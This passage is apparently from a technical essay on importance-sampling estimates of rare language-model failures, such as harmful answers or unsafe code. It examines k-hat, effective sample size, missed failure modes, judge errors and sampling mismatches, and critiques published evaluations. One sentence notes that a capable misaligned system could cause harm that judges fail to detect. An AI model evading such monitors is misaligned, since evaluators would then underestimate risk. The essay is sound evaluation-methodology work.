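For 20 hits, M is the smaller of 4 and 13.4, so there are four tail points. Both packages require five. The loo source file *Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)* then issues a warning and reports k-hat as infinity. The posterior package, asked to fit the upper tail only, returns a missing value. Its default setting fits both tails and behaves differently. As the code in *Pareto khat diagnostic* shows, it raises the number of tail points to five and goes ahead. An evaluator who leaves the default in place can therefore get a k-hat from 20 hits, or even fewer, without having asked for so small a fit. (In the running example the result is still missing, because the five lightest hits have the same weight.)

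The minimum number of hits also differs slightly. The published rule rounds M down, so it needs 25 hits to reach five tail points. The posterior package also needs 25 when it fits only the upper tail. The loo package rounds M up, so it needs only 21. The running example has 20 hits, one fewer than loo needs.

The evaluator can force a fit by applying loo's fitting function by hand to the five heaviest hits. This gives a raw estimate of about 0.65, which becomes a k-hat of about 0.55 after it is pulled towards the prior value of 0.5. With only five tail points, the prior value counts twice as much as the raw estimate. This k-hat would be below the limit for 1,000 weights but above the limit for 20.

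Smoothing the weights with this fit lowers the heaviest hit's weight from 0.060 to about 0.032 and the estimate of μ from $1.0\times10^{-4}$ to about $7.5\times10^{-5}$. The event ESS rises from 2.65 to about 4.4, and the relative standard error falls from 61% to about 47%. The evaluator would then report a lower failure probability with a smaller error bar, based on a curve fitted to five points. With so few hits, it is better to report that no tail estimate is possible.

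### Ties

The Pareto fit also fails when all the tail values are equal, because there is no spread to fit. loo warns and again reports infinity, while posterior returns a missing value. Yet equal event weights are the goal when designing a proposal. Suppose an evaluator draws 5,000 responses from the even proposal in the first section and gets 100 hits that all weigh 0.005. The event ESS is 100 and the estimate is about as good as 100 hits can make it, but loo reports the worst possible k-hat.

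Exact ties across a whole tail are unlikely for long, varied responses, because each text has its own product of token ratios. They are more likely when the failure is a short, fixed string, such as a particular command, and the proposal repeatedly produces the same response. The fit still runs with partial ties, like the three hits of weight 0.004 in the running example, but they violate its assumption of a continuous distribution.

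An infinite k-hat from loo can mean that the tail has too few points, is full of zeros or has equal weights, and only the warning distinguishes some of these cases. Stan's *Package 'loo'* lists separate warning classes for a tail with too few samples and for one whose values are all the same. An automated check should therefore record the warning along with k-hat.

### The sampling error of k-hat

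Even when there are enough hits for a fit, k-hat is estimated from few points. For large M, the standard error of a good estimator of k is about $(1+k)/\sqrt M$, and the pull towards 0.5 multiplies this by M/(M + 10). The table applies this to different numbers of hits, with a true k of 0.5. The formula is only a rough approximation for the first row.

| Hits | Tail points | Influence of the prior value 0.5 | Limit for k-hat | Standard error of k-hat |
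|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 67% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 20 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 60 | 14% | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 2,200 | 140 | 7% | 0.70 | 0.12 |

With 25 hits the standard error looks no worse than with 100, but only because the prior largely determines the estimate. To get below the limit of 0.28, the raw estimate must be below about −0.15, so the five heaviest hits must look like draws from a distribution with a maximum. A proposal with moderately uneven weights will usually fail this test, more because of the number of hits than because of the tail.

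At 100 hits the prior no longer affects the verdict, because k-hat is below 0.5 exactly when the raw estimate is. The verdict is still often wrong. By the same approximation, a tail with a true k of 0.3 fails about 25% of the time, and one with a true k of 0.7 passes about 30% of the time. Getting 100 hits at a hit rate of 2% takes 5,000 responses.

Vehtari and colleagues show how to get an approximate distribution for k from the intermediate results of the fit, and plot it for 20, 100 and 1,000 tail points. In practice they use only the point estimate, k-hat, because they found no added benefit in computing quantities such as the probability that k is below 0.7. That is reasonable for the thousands of weights they usually have. But with 100 hits, k-hat values of 0.45 and 0.55 are practically the same result, even though they fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 limit, so an evaluator who reports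 k-hat should also report how many hits were used to fit the tail.

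## What can all three diagnostics miss?

Suppose the target model fails in way A with probability $2\times10^{-5}$ and in way B with probability $8\times10^{-5}$, so μ is $10^{-4}$. The proposal fails in way A with probability 0.2, but in way B with probability only $10^{-6}$. If the proposal scales the probability of all failures of one kind by the same factor, each A hit has weight $2\times10^{-5}/0.2=10^{-4}$ and each B hit has weight $8\times10^{-5}/10^{-6}=80$.

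A sample of 1,000 responses contains about 200 A hits and almost never a B hit:

| | Runs without a B hit (99.9%) | Runs with one B hit (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of μ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.08 |
| Estimate divided by μ | 0.2 | 800 |
| Event ESS | 200 | 1.0 |
| Largest share over hits | 0.5% | 99.98% |
| Relative standard error | 6% | 100% |

So 999 runs in 1,000 give an estimate that is five times too low, with excellent diagnostics. K-hat gives no warning either. If the A weights vary by up to 10% around $10^{-4}$, it comes out well below zero, against a limit of 0.57 for 200 hits. (Exactly equal weights make the fit fail, however good the proposal is.)

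The estimator is still unbiased, because the expected event weight of one response is $0.2\times10^{-4}+10^{-6}\times80=10^{-4}$, which is μ. But 80% of that expected value comes from the one run in a thousand that overestimates μ by a factor of 800.

In a typical run, μ lies about 63 reported standard errors above the estimate. Collecting ten times as many responses raises the event ESS to 2,000 and cuts the reported error to 2%, but 99% of these larger runs still contain no B hit. With 1,000 responses, the true relative standard error is about 2,500% using the proposal, which is worse than the 320% from direct sampling.

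No other formula based on the event weights can fix this. A second target could fail in way A just as often but never in way B. A run without a B hit would contain the same hits with the same weights for both targets, so any diagnostic computed from them would give the same result, even though the estimate is right for the second target and five times too low for the first. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any method that evaluates the target at finitely many points with finite precision, there are two targets that look identical at those points but differ almost completely in how much the proposal misses.

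Xu studied neural samplers, which are generative models trained to imitate a distribution known only up to a constant. One test target was a mixture of eight normal distributions. A sampler that reproduced a single component exactly had a full-sample ESS of 98% to 99.6% of the sample size but missed 87% of the target. Samplers that had learned two components had an ESS of 91% to 97% and missed 78% to 87%. Xu also proves that if a sampler's probabilities within the part of the target it covers are correct to within a factor of $e^{\delta}$, the ESS is at least $e^{-4\delta}$ of the sample size, however much of the target it misses.

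Rare-event researchers describe the same danger. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) notes that a poor proposal may produce many hits with moderate weights, so the sample variance looks reliable even though the estimate is far too low. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that safety tests of self-driving software can produce underestimates that go undetected.

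Importance sampling also greatly underestimated a language model's failure rate in one of the encryption tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues gave to Qwen3-8B. The proposal produced 309 failures in 1,024 responses, but the estimated failure rate was about 77 times lower than the rate from direct sampling, which found 21 failures in 175,104 responses. None of those 21 failing programs appeared among the proposal's failures. The 95% interval for the ratio of the estimated rate to the directly sampled rate ran only from 0.008 to 0.02, and much of that width probably comes from the direct count.

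### Do the weights average 1?

The importance weights of all responses, failures or not, should average 1. If the proposal cannot reach part of the target, the average should be lower, and Xu proves that the expected shortfall equals the probability of the unreachable part under the target. In Xu's setting, users would first have to estimate an unknown normalising constant. For a language model the constant is 1, so the average can be compared with 1 without this estimate.

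The average weight cannot reveal a missing rare failure, though. In the two-way example, a run without a B hit should average about 0.99992 rather than 1, because the missing probability is only $8\times10^{-5}$. If the proposal's ordinary responses occur in the same relative proportions as the target's, they weigh about 1.25 each, the A hits weigh almost nothing, and the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.5. With 1,000 responses, the average has a standard error of 0.016, about 200 times the shortfall. Reducing the standard error to half the shortfall would take roughly 160 million responses, and a B hit would probably appear within the first few million.

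This limitation applies to every rare event, because the missing failures account for at most μ of the total probability. A sharper check would compare the average event weight, computed from the hits alone, with its correct value, but this requires knowing μ, the quantity being estimated.

The check is more useful for finding software errors, although an average other than 1 does not always mean the code is wrong. For long texts, the average weight in most samples is well below 1 even when every weight is correct.

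### Errors in sampling and scoring

All three diagnostics depend only on the relative sizes of the weights. An error that multiplies every event weight by 20 therefore makes the estimate 20 times too high but leaves event ESS, the largest share and k-hat unchanged.

Truncated sampling can cause such an error. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, while top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Both discard the rest and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Suppose the proposal is identical to the target except for truncation, which discards 3% of the probability at each of 100 tokens. Then about 95% of the target's responses contain at least one discarded token, and the proposal can never produce them.

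Whether the evaluator notices depends on which probabilities the software reports:

- If it reports the probabilities after truncation, every weight is $0.97^{100}$, or about 0.048. The average weight is far below 1, which exposes the lost responses.
- If it reports the probabilities before truncation, every weight is 1. The average is perfect, but the weights are 21 times too high for responses that the proposal can produce, and the others are still missing.

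This is especially likely to affect failures, because safety training often makes a failure depend on a token the model rarely picks. Angell and colleagues generated their repeated samples at temperature 1.0, and Reichherzer and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary.

Sampling at a lower temperature favours probable tokens more strongly. Suppose the proposal gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, but the evaluator generates samples at temperature 0.7 and calculates their probabilities at temperature 1. The rarer token then appears 4.2% of the time, while the software records its probability as 10%. A failure that depends on three such tokens gets about one-fourteenth of the correct weight, before counting the errors at its other tokens.

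Another mistake is to generate and score everything correctly at temperature 1 when the deployed model runs at 0.7. The diagnostics can't detect this because they use only the weights, which are correct for temperature 1. If a token has probability 0.01 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, its probability at 0.7 is 0.0014, so the estimate could be seven times too high for a failure that depends on that token.

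Two programs can compute different token probabilities for the same model, even with matching settings. Li and colleagues explain that the fast software used to generate text differs from training software in its numerical routines and precision, and that low-precision generation widens the gap. Suppose the discrepancies in token log-probability are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 500 tokens, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.22, which typically changes a weight by about 25%. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, the typical change is a factor of nine. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so a constant error of 0.01 per token changes the weight by a factor of 148.

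Li and colleagues list several other causes of wrong ratios in reinforcement learning that also apply to evaluation. Converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens, so the scoring program evaluates a sequence the proposal never generated. Passing the original token IDs to the scoring program avoids this. Filtering is another cause. If the evaluator drops overly long responses, for instance, the remaining ones no longer come from q.

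Two tests find many of these errors with little computation and no observed failures. The first is to turn the steering off, so that proposal and target are the same model, and check that every weight is 1. This tests for numerical disagreement when the two sets of probabilities come from different programs, but it misses truncation if both programs ignore it. The second is to generate the first token of a response several thousand times and compare the frequencies with the reported probabilities, which should reveal truncation or a wrong temperature. Such checks do find problems; for example, Reichherzer and colleagues left one case out of a comparison because its likelihood ratios had failed a consistency check.

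### Judge errors

Importance sampling estimates the probability that the *judge* will flag a response from the target. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary response in 10,000, a true failure probability of $10^{-4}$ becomes an estimate of $2\times10^{-4}$, even with perfect weights. Direct sampling has the same problem, but importance sampling adds a further difficulty because the evaluator mostly sees the judge's verdicts on the proposal's texts, which may be garbled or off-topic if the steering is strong.

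Wrongly flagged gibberish usually does little harm to the estimate, because the target would almost never produce it and so its weight is tiny. But it inflates the number of hits. If 100 such hits joined the 20 in the running example, the limit for k-hat would rise from 0.23 to 0.52 even though the evidence had not improved.

A judge's plain error rate on the proposal's hits is therefore a poor guide to the error in the estimate. In the running example, if the judge was wrong about the fifteen lightest hits, 75% of the hits are mistakes, but removing them lowers the estimate by only 18%. A single mistake about the heaviest hit would change the estimate far more. An evaluator who audits the judge by hand should weight each mistake by the hit's importance weight.

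Failures that the judge misses are harder to find. In the two-way example, one run in a thousand contains a B hit. If the judge misses it, the estimate stays at $2\times10^{-5}$ and the event diagnostics still look normal. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judges don't detect. For sycophancy and hallucination, they counted a response only if it also scored at least 50 out of 100 for coherence. This removes gibberish but makes the result depend on a second judgement.

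As real failures become rarer, the judge's mistakes can dominate the estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues used automated tests to check whether generated code loaded untrusted files safely. For two fine-tuned versions of the model, direct sampling found 5 failures in 50,000 responses and 8 in 100,000. In all 13, the code used the safe loading function but did not catch the error that a malicious file triggers, so it failed the test without showing the unsafe behaviour the test was meant to detect.

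### A second proposal

Checking for a missed kind of failure requires information from outside the sample. Xu argues that detecting missing probability is easier than sampling it correctly, because one example from each missed region is enough. In the two-way example, one B failure from any source would be enough, because scoring it under both models gives a weight of 80.

One possible source is a second proposal built by a different method, such as prompting or fine-tuning instead of steering. Suppose A and B each appear in 1% of its responses, and each A hit has a weight of 0.002 and each B hit a weight of 0.008. A sample of 1,000 responses then contains about ten of each. The estimate is $10^{-4}$, with an event ESS of about 15 and a relative standard error of 26%.

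The two estimates, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, are about three standard errors apart, so the evaluator knows something is wrong. The first proposal has an event ESS of 200 and the second only 15, so choosing by event ESS would select the wrong estimate. The evaluator can confirm which estimate is wrong by scoring the second proposal's hits under the first.

Agreement between two proposals' estimates is weaker evidence that both are right than disagreement is that at least one is wrong, especially when the proposals are similar. In the encryption task, Reichherzer and colleagues also used a different rule to choose a second proposal from the same family of amplified models. Its estimate was about 62 times too low, and the first proposal's was 77 times too low. Two proposals that push the model in the same direction can easily undersample the same failures.

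Comparing members of one family can still expose a fragile estimate. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues increased the amplification step by step. At one setting, a single response sequence supplied 99.1% of the estimate. At the next setting, that sequence did not appear, and the estimate was 283 times lower than the direct count.

The same responses can support a second estimator that relies on different assumptions. Reichherzer and colleagues measured how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with amplification and extrapolated linearly back to the target. In the encryption task, this estimate was 1.31 times the direct count, so the hundredfold gap between the two estimators would have been a warning even without the count. But the linear extrapolation overestimated the failure rate by a factor of five for an earlier version of the same model, and both estimators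 were at least eight times too low for one of the file-loading models.

### Failures from the target itself

The most direct test of coverage is to collect failures from the target and compute their weights under the proposal. For neural samplers used in physics, *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) similarly explains that an ESS computed from the sampler's own output is not sensitive to regions the sampler misses, whereas a "forward" ESS computed from target samples can detect them. However, target samples may take a lot of computation to obtain. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) also finds ESS more useful when computed on samples from the target.

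In the two-way example, 80% of the target's failures are of kind B. Each kind B failure has a weight of 80, so one in a sample of 1,000 would add 800 times μ to the estimate. Three failures drawn from the target include at least one of kind B with probability 99%. Finding each failure takes about 10,000 direct samples, so the test needs around 30,000 responses, compared with 1,000 for the original estimate.

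If all three failures had moderate weights, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that neglected kinds make up less than 63% of μ. Ten such failures would lower that figure to 26%. But ten failures from direct sampling also give an estimate of μ with a relative error of about 32%, so there is less need for importance sampling. The test makes more sense when the evaluator can reuse one proposal for many similar prompts or model versions.

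Incident reports, deployment logs and red-teaming can supply failures more easily. These failures do not occur in the same proportions as under the target, so their average weight is not very informative, but a single failure with a very large weight is enough to show a gap in coverage. The total target probability of the distinct failing responses found is also a lower bound on μ. If that total is $5\times10^{-5}$, an estimate of $2\times10^{-5}$ must be too low. The bound is mainly useful for short failures, since any single long text has a negligible probability.

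A search can stop finding new high-probability regions before it has found them all. Xu's method repeatedly searches for these regions from random starting points and checks whether the sampler covers them. It has an automatic test for whether the search has found everything. Of 60 trial configurations, 16 passed this test, and 15 of those were accurate. In the other, the search had found only four of eight regions, and the estimate of the missing probability was off by 0.29.

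### Direct sampling on less rare events

Another check is to run the whole procedure on prompts where the target fails often enough for failures to be counted directly, say once in 100 or 1,000 responses, and compare the estimate with the direct count. A wrong temperature, a truncated proposal or a mistake in the weights should make the two differ clearly. This does not test the judge, because both estimates use the same one.

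It is a weaker test of coverage, because the mixture of failures can change as the overall failure rate falls. Suppose that before safety training the target fails in way A with probability $10^{-2}$ and in way B with probability $10^{-4}$. A proposal that neglects B then gives an estimate only 1% too low. If training makes A 500 times rarer but B only 1.25 times rarer, the probabilities become $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, as in the two-way example, and the same proposal gives an estimate one fifth of the true value.

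The encryption task shows how large this effect can be. Reichherzer and colleagues used the same 1,024 responses to estimate the failure probability of an earlier and a later version of the fine-tuned model. The earlier version failed about 0.4% of the time, and the estimate was 1.32 times the direct count. The later version failed about 0.012% of the time, and the estimate was too low by a factor of 77. Agreement on the earlier version would have given false confidence in the estimate for the later one, where failures were rarer.

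### Repeated runs

Repeating the whole experiment can also test whether the reported confidence intervals are accurate. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for language models answering school mathematics problems with randomly varied names and numbers. For each sample size, they drew 100 independent sample sets, computed a 99% confidence interval from each, and calculated the share of intervals that contained a reference value based on a billion resampled answers. They reported only estimates for which this share was within one percentage point of 99%.

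This check requires the reference value. In the two-way example, 100 runs of 1,000 responses have a 90% chance of containing no B hit. If so, the estimates cluster around $2\times10^{-5}$ with a spread of about 6%, which matches the reported standard errors, yet every interval excludes μ. Repeating runs with a fixed proposal cannot realistically expose a failure that the proposal produces once in a million responses.

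Rebuilding the proposal for each run, with new training examples or a new pilot sample, tests more than repeating runs with the same proposal. In a six-case experiment by Reichherzer and colleagues, a pilot of 32 responses for each candidate proposal kept the 95th-percentile error to a factor of 1.84. With 16 responses, two of the pilots missed an important kind of failure, and the factor rose to 4.52. An evaluator who had repeated the small pilots might have noticed that their results disagreed.

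### Intermediate events

An evaluator can also look for milder versions of a rare failure. In Angell and colleagues' harmfulness tests, a judge scores each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and scores of 0.75 or more count as harmful. Direct sampling may find enough responses scoring at least 0.25 to show which kinds of failure the target tends towards. Computing the probability of these responses under the proposal may then reveal a kind that the proposal rarely produces, before anyone has seen a severe example.

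This works only if the severe failures have milder forms that are common enough to find. Suppose that the target produces at least a mild form of A in 1% of responses, and one in 500 of those is severe. It produces at least a mild form of B in 0.01% of responses, and 80% of those are severe. These figures again give severe failure rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ for A and $8\times10^{-5}$ for B. In 90% of samples of 1,000 target responses, B does not appear. A method that starts from mild failures and works towards severe ones will then reach only severe cases of A. Its final estimate will be a fifth of the true rate, even if every stage has plenty of samples. Some failures, such as a single destructive command, may have no milder form.

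Arief and colleagues class subset sampling, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, as a general-purpose method without a full guarantee. Their own method estimates an upper bound on the failure probability rather than the probability itself. They train a classifier to enclose the whole set of failures, so that any error makes the bound too high rather than too low. The guarantee that no failure falls outside the enclosed set depends on a geometric condition, roughly that making the inputs more extreme never turns a failure back into a success. That may be reasonable for some physical systems, but a language model's possible responses have no obvious order from less to more extreme.

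## What do published language-model estimates show?

Researchers usually test importance-sampling estimates against direct counts, which works only where failures are common enough to count. Weight diagnostics matter most where failures are rarer than that, but published studies report them inconsistently.

Wu and Hilton compared two importance samplers with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. They used small transformers, for which very large direct-sampling runs were feasible as references. They also fitted a correction to the estimates, which affects how to interpret the results. Collapsed estimates are usually too low, and if a method is typically 2.5 times too low across many test cases, multiplying its output by 2.5 removes much of the error. But an evaluator can only fit such a correction on cases with known answers, and the factor may be wrong for a rarer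 failure or a different model. Because the same correction applies to every estimate, it also can't be used to tell collapsed estimates from sound ones.

### Agreement with direct counts

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on much larger, safety-trained models. For each of five target models, they chose one proposal using a tenth of their 313 harmful requests, then drew 1,000 responses from it for every request. They compared the resulting estimates with direct counts from 10,000 responses per request. For most requests, the estimates agreed well with these counts, and they were closer than direct-sampling estimates based on the same number of responses. They estimated that importance sampling reduced the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

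Results were similar on 20 questions designed to invite flattery and 20 designed to invite fabrication. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

Two choices limit what we can learn from the comparison on harmful requests. First, it excludes every request for which the direct count was zero. Olmo-3-7B, one of the models, gave a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the 313 requests in 10,000 attempts, so its comparison covers about 56 of them. Second, the comparison raises any estimate below $10^{-6}$ to that value.

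One of these choices can exaggerate the disagreement between the two estimates, and the other can understate it. Suppose a request has a true failure probability of $10^{-5}$. It enters the comparison only if at least one of the 10,000 direct responses is a failure, which happens about 10% of the time. The direct estimate is then at least $10^{-4}$, so a perfect importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low. But if the importance-sampling estimate were $10^{-11}$ and the direct estimate $10^{-4}$, the disagreement would be recorded as hundredfold, although the actual ratio is ten million.

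Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their direct counts are unreliable at very low probabilities. Even ten failures in 10,000 responses give a 95% interval from about $4.8\times10^{-4}$ to $1.8\times10^{-3}$. The comparison with these counts is therefore decent evidence that the method works for probabilities of about $10^{-3}$ and above, but weak evidence about how it performs much below $10^{-4}$.

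The paper's text and appendices give no effective sample size, largest-weight share or k-hat for any request. Computing the first two would have required no further sampling, because the estimate already uses every event weight. The same is true of k-hat where there were enough hits. These diagnostics would have been especially useful here because one proposal served all the requests for a given model. A proposal that works well for one request can work badly for another, and averaging the error over requests hides this.

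### What can an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² mean?

Angell and colleagues also generated 25 rewordings for each of 309 of the requests and estimated the failure probability of each rewording. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5.0\times10^{-12}$ with the original wording and $1.5\times10^{-3}$ with the highest-scoring rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding estimates for the same request were 0 and 0.14.

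If the estimate of $5.0\times10^{-12}$ came from 1,000 responses, the event weights added up to $5\times10^{-9}$. Even if a single hit supplied the whole sum, the proposal was 200 million times as likely as the target to produce that response. This is good evidence that Phi-4 would almost never write that particular response, but much weaker evidence that it would almost never fail, because it may fail in other ways that the proposal rarely produces.

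The missing diagnostics would show how precise the estimate is, but only for the kinds of failure that the proposal produces. If one hit supplied nearly all of the estimate, another sample of 1,000 responses could easily give a value that differs by several orders of magnitude. The estimate would be fairly precise if a hundred hits had similar weights.

If 10,000 responses sampled directly from the target contained no failure, the failure probability is below about $3\times10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence, whether or not the proposal covers every failure. That limit is 60 million times the published estimate of $5\times10^{-12}$, and any claim that the probability is below the limit depends on the proposal's coverage. I would therefore read estimates of $5\times10^{-12}$ and 0 in much the same way, as cases where the proposal's failures contribute almost nothing to the target's failure probability.

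The large estimates are better supported than the tiny ones. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 direct responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The wording of a request therefore affects the chance of a harmful response. But 100 responses are too few to measure probabilities well below 1%, so this check cannot confirm the tiny estimates for the original wordings. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is also more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

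The selection effect matters for forecasts too. To predict the worst case among n future requests, Angell and colleagues take F(τ), the fraction of requests whose failure probability is at most τ, and calculate

$$P(\text{at least one request exceeds }\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

Predictions made from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings matched the other 70% well. But the probabilities in both parts apparently came from importance sampling, so this comparison would not reveal an error common to both.

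This formula is sensitive to rare overestimates. Suppose that one request in 1,000 has an estimate above τ only because of a single heavy weight. The formula then forecasts a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will exceed τ, even if no request's true value does. Computing the largest-weight share for each estimate would take little computation and would help find the few that need rechecking.

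### An effective sample size of 732 and a spread of 315%

Liu and colleagues report effective sample size alongside error, so their paper is the most useful of these for judging the diagnostic. They compare their Weighted Ensemble method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo (twisted SMC) and LMTailRisk, the released code of Angell and colleagues, both of which train a proposal. They ran both of these methods themselves, using the default settings for LMTailRisk. People who propose a new method have less reason to tune the old ones, so these results are better evidence about effective sample size than about which method is best.

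The first test estimates the probability that a small story-writing model continues a given opening with something toxic. Liu and colleagues repeated each method with different random seeds. The table compares the relative standard error that each ESS implies for one run of independent draws with the relative standard deviation observed between runs (the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean).

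| Method | Runs with an estimate of zero | Reported ESS | Error implied by the ESS | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 12.5% | 732 | 3.4% | 315% |
| LMTailRisk | 10.9% | 747 | 3.3% | 223% |
| Weighted Ensemble, version with the largest gain | 2.9% | 752 | 3.5% | 155% |
| Weighted Ensemble, guided by toxicity score only | 5.9% | 751 | 3.6% | 258% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random grouping (control) | 91.2% | 4,085 | 1.3% | 327% |

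The paper's efficiency figures confirm that the published "±" values are standard deviations between runs, not standard errors of the mean. For example, the formula gives the reported gain of 2.16 over direct sampling for the best Weighted Ensemble version only if the "±" values are standard deviations.

For twisted SMC, the spread is over 90 times what an effective sample size (ESS) of 732 implies. Runs that return zero explain only a small part of this. If 12.5% of the runs gave zero and all the others agreed exactly, the spread would be 38% of the mean. The rest must come from a few very large estimates. With a mean of $1.37\times10^{-5}$ and a standard deviation of $4.31\times10^{-5}$ over 40 runs, at least one run must have given an estimate more than eleven times the reference value. Applying the ESS formula to the 40 estimates gives a value below four, so the published average is equivalent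 to an average of about four equally weighted runs.

The twisted SMC proposal produced toxic stories in 44.7% of its responses on average. No proposal with a hit rate anywhere near that could produce 4,096 responses without a single hit, so training must have produced a much worse proposal in the runs that returned zero. An effective sample size computed within one run cannot show how much the estimate depends on which proposal training produced.

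A second possible explanation is that the ESS column does not report the event ESS that Liu and colleagues define. An event ESS cannot exceed the number of hits. The random control has a hit rate of 0.1%, or about 14 hits among 14,336 responses, yet its reported ESS is 4,085. A full-sample ESS could be that large.

The other Weighted Ensemble rows also suggest that the column contains full-sample values. Their hit rates range from 54% to 97%, but their effective sample sizes all lie between 751 and 764, which would be a strange coincidence if they were calculated from event weights. Under either interpretation, the reported values did not show how large the error was. Full-sample values measure how even the weights are over all responses, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the error in a rare-event estimate. If the column instead contains event values for the trained proposals,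 those values did not reflect most of the error.

The number of runs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues report 40 seeds, and 12.5% is 5 out of 40. But the Weighted Ensemble zero rates of 2.9%, 5.9%, 8.8% and 91.2% correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 31 runs out of 34, and the 10.9% for LMTailRisk is not a whole number of runs out of either 34 or 40. If some runs are missing, the true spreads could be larger or smaller than the published ones.

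### Small errors from a noisy reference

The paper's error column makes the methods look much more accurate than the spread between runs does, because each error is the difference between the reference and the average estimate over all runs. One Weighted Ensemble version has an error of 1.0% by this measure, but the standard deviation of its runs is 166% of their mean, and that larger figure is the relevant one for anyone who uses the method once.

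The reference probability is also too imprecise to support an error figure like 1.0%. It is $1.24\times10^{-5}$, estimated from 1,048,576 direct samples, which means 13 toxic stories. The 95% interval runs from about $6.6\times10^{-6}$ to $2.1\times10^{-5}$. Six of the seven published averages fall inside it, and the seventh, from the random control, is barely above it. The errors of 1%, 4%, 10% and 35% in the column therefore don't show which methods are more accurate.

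An estimate from 14,336 direct samples would have a standard deviation of about $2.9\times10^{-5}$. The best Weighted Ensemble version has a smaller standard deviation, $2.0\times10^{-5}$, while LMTailRisk ($3.7\times10^{-5}$) and twisted SMC ($4.3\times10^{-5}$) have larger ones.

Liu and colleagues report efficiency gains only for their own method. Applying the same formula to the other methods and counting all 14,336 samples gives 0.63 for LMTailRisk and 0.47 for twisted SMC. Both are below 1, so direct sampling would have been more efficient. Counting only the 4,096 samples used for the estimate gives 2.2 and 1.6. An evaluator who could train an LMTailRisk proposal once and reuse it many times would therefore do about as well as with the best Weighted Ensemble version.

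An event ESS of 732 would mean a roughly 4,000-fold gain over direct sampling, which would find an average of 0.18 hits in 14,336 responses.

### Small effective sample sizes are more honest

The second test uses Llama-3.1-8B and harmful requests, with one request per category, five runs and a total of 1,024 responses per run. The trained proposals use 768 of these for training and 256 for the estimate. Each cell on the right gives the reported event ESS, then the error of the average estimate.

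| Category | Reference probability | Hits expected from 1,024 direct responses | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk | Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | Weighted Ensemble, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 27 | 3.85 (54%) | 5.92 (31%) | 4.74 (32%) | 5.88 (14%) |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 39 | 2.21 (79%) | 4.73 (44%) | 2.81 (46%) | 6.01 (16%) |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 2.6 | 0 (100%) | 1.00 (129%) | 1.25 (61%) | 1.59 (26%) |

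Here the ESS values are consistent with the hit rates. Within each category, methods with a higher ESS mostly have smaller errors. All the values are also low, which indicates that the estimate from one run is rough. An ESS of 5.88 corresponds to a relative standard error of about 41%.

All four methods compare poorly with the hit-count baseline. In the disinformation category, 1,024 direct responses would contain about 27 failures and give a relative standard error of 19%, while no method has an ESS above 6. Direct sampling would have been the better choice for all three requests, because these failures are not really rare and importance sampling adds little when direct sampling finds dozens of them.

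The LMTailRisk figures also show that an event ESS close to the number of hits isn't enough to make a proposal useful. The proposal must also produce more hits than direct sampling would. In the disinformation category, the trained proposal produced six hits among 256 responses (2.34%) with an ESS of 5.92, so the weights of the hits are nearly equal. But the target model itself fails in 2.59% of its responses, slightly more often than the proposal.

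In the first two categories, all eight averages are 14% to 79% below the reference. The references are based on 259 and 379 direct failures, so their own errors are only about 5% to 6%. Skewed estimates are usually too low in this way when there are only a few short runs.

In the illegal-goods result for LMTailRisk, the ESS is a better indicator of the error than the standard deviation. The published estimate is $5.72\times10^{-3}$, more than twice the reference of $2.50\times10^{-3}$. Its standard deviation is $1.31\times10^{-3}$, or 23% of the mean, which would suggest a fairly accurate estimate. The ESS of 1.00 correctly indicates an error of around 100%.

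The counts probably explain this. A hit rate of 0.391% is one hit in 256. Runs with one hit each, all with similar weights, will give estimates that are close to one another but far from the true value. One hit of weight 1 among 256 responses gives an estimate of $3.9\times10^{-3}$, which is 56% too high.

The probability of getting exactly one hit in each of five runs is at most 0.7%. One possible explanation for this pattern is that the averages leave out runs without a hit, which would also raise the estimate. Reports of repeated runs should therefore give the number of hits in every run, including runs with none.

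### Widening the definition of failure

A proposal is built for one definition of failure, and evaluators sometimes change the definition afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such a change by lowering the toxicity score that counts as a failure from 5 to 3 and re-scoring the stories they already had. The lower threshold raised the reference probability for one story opening from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$.

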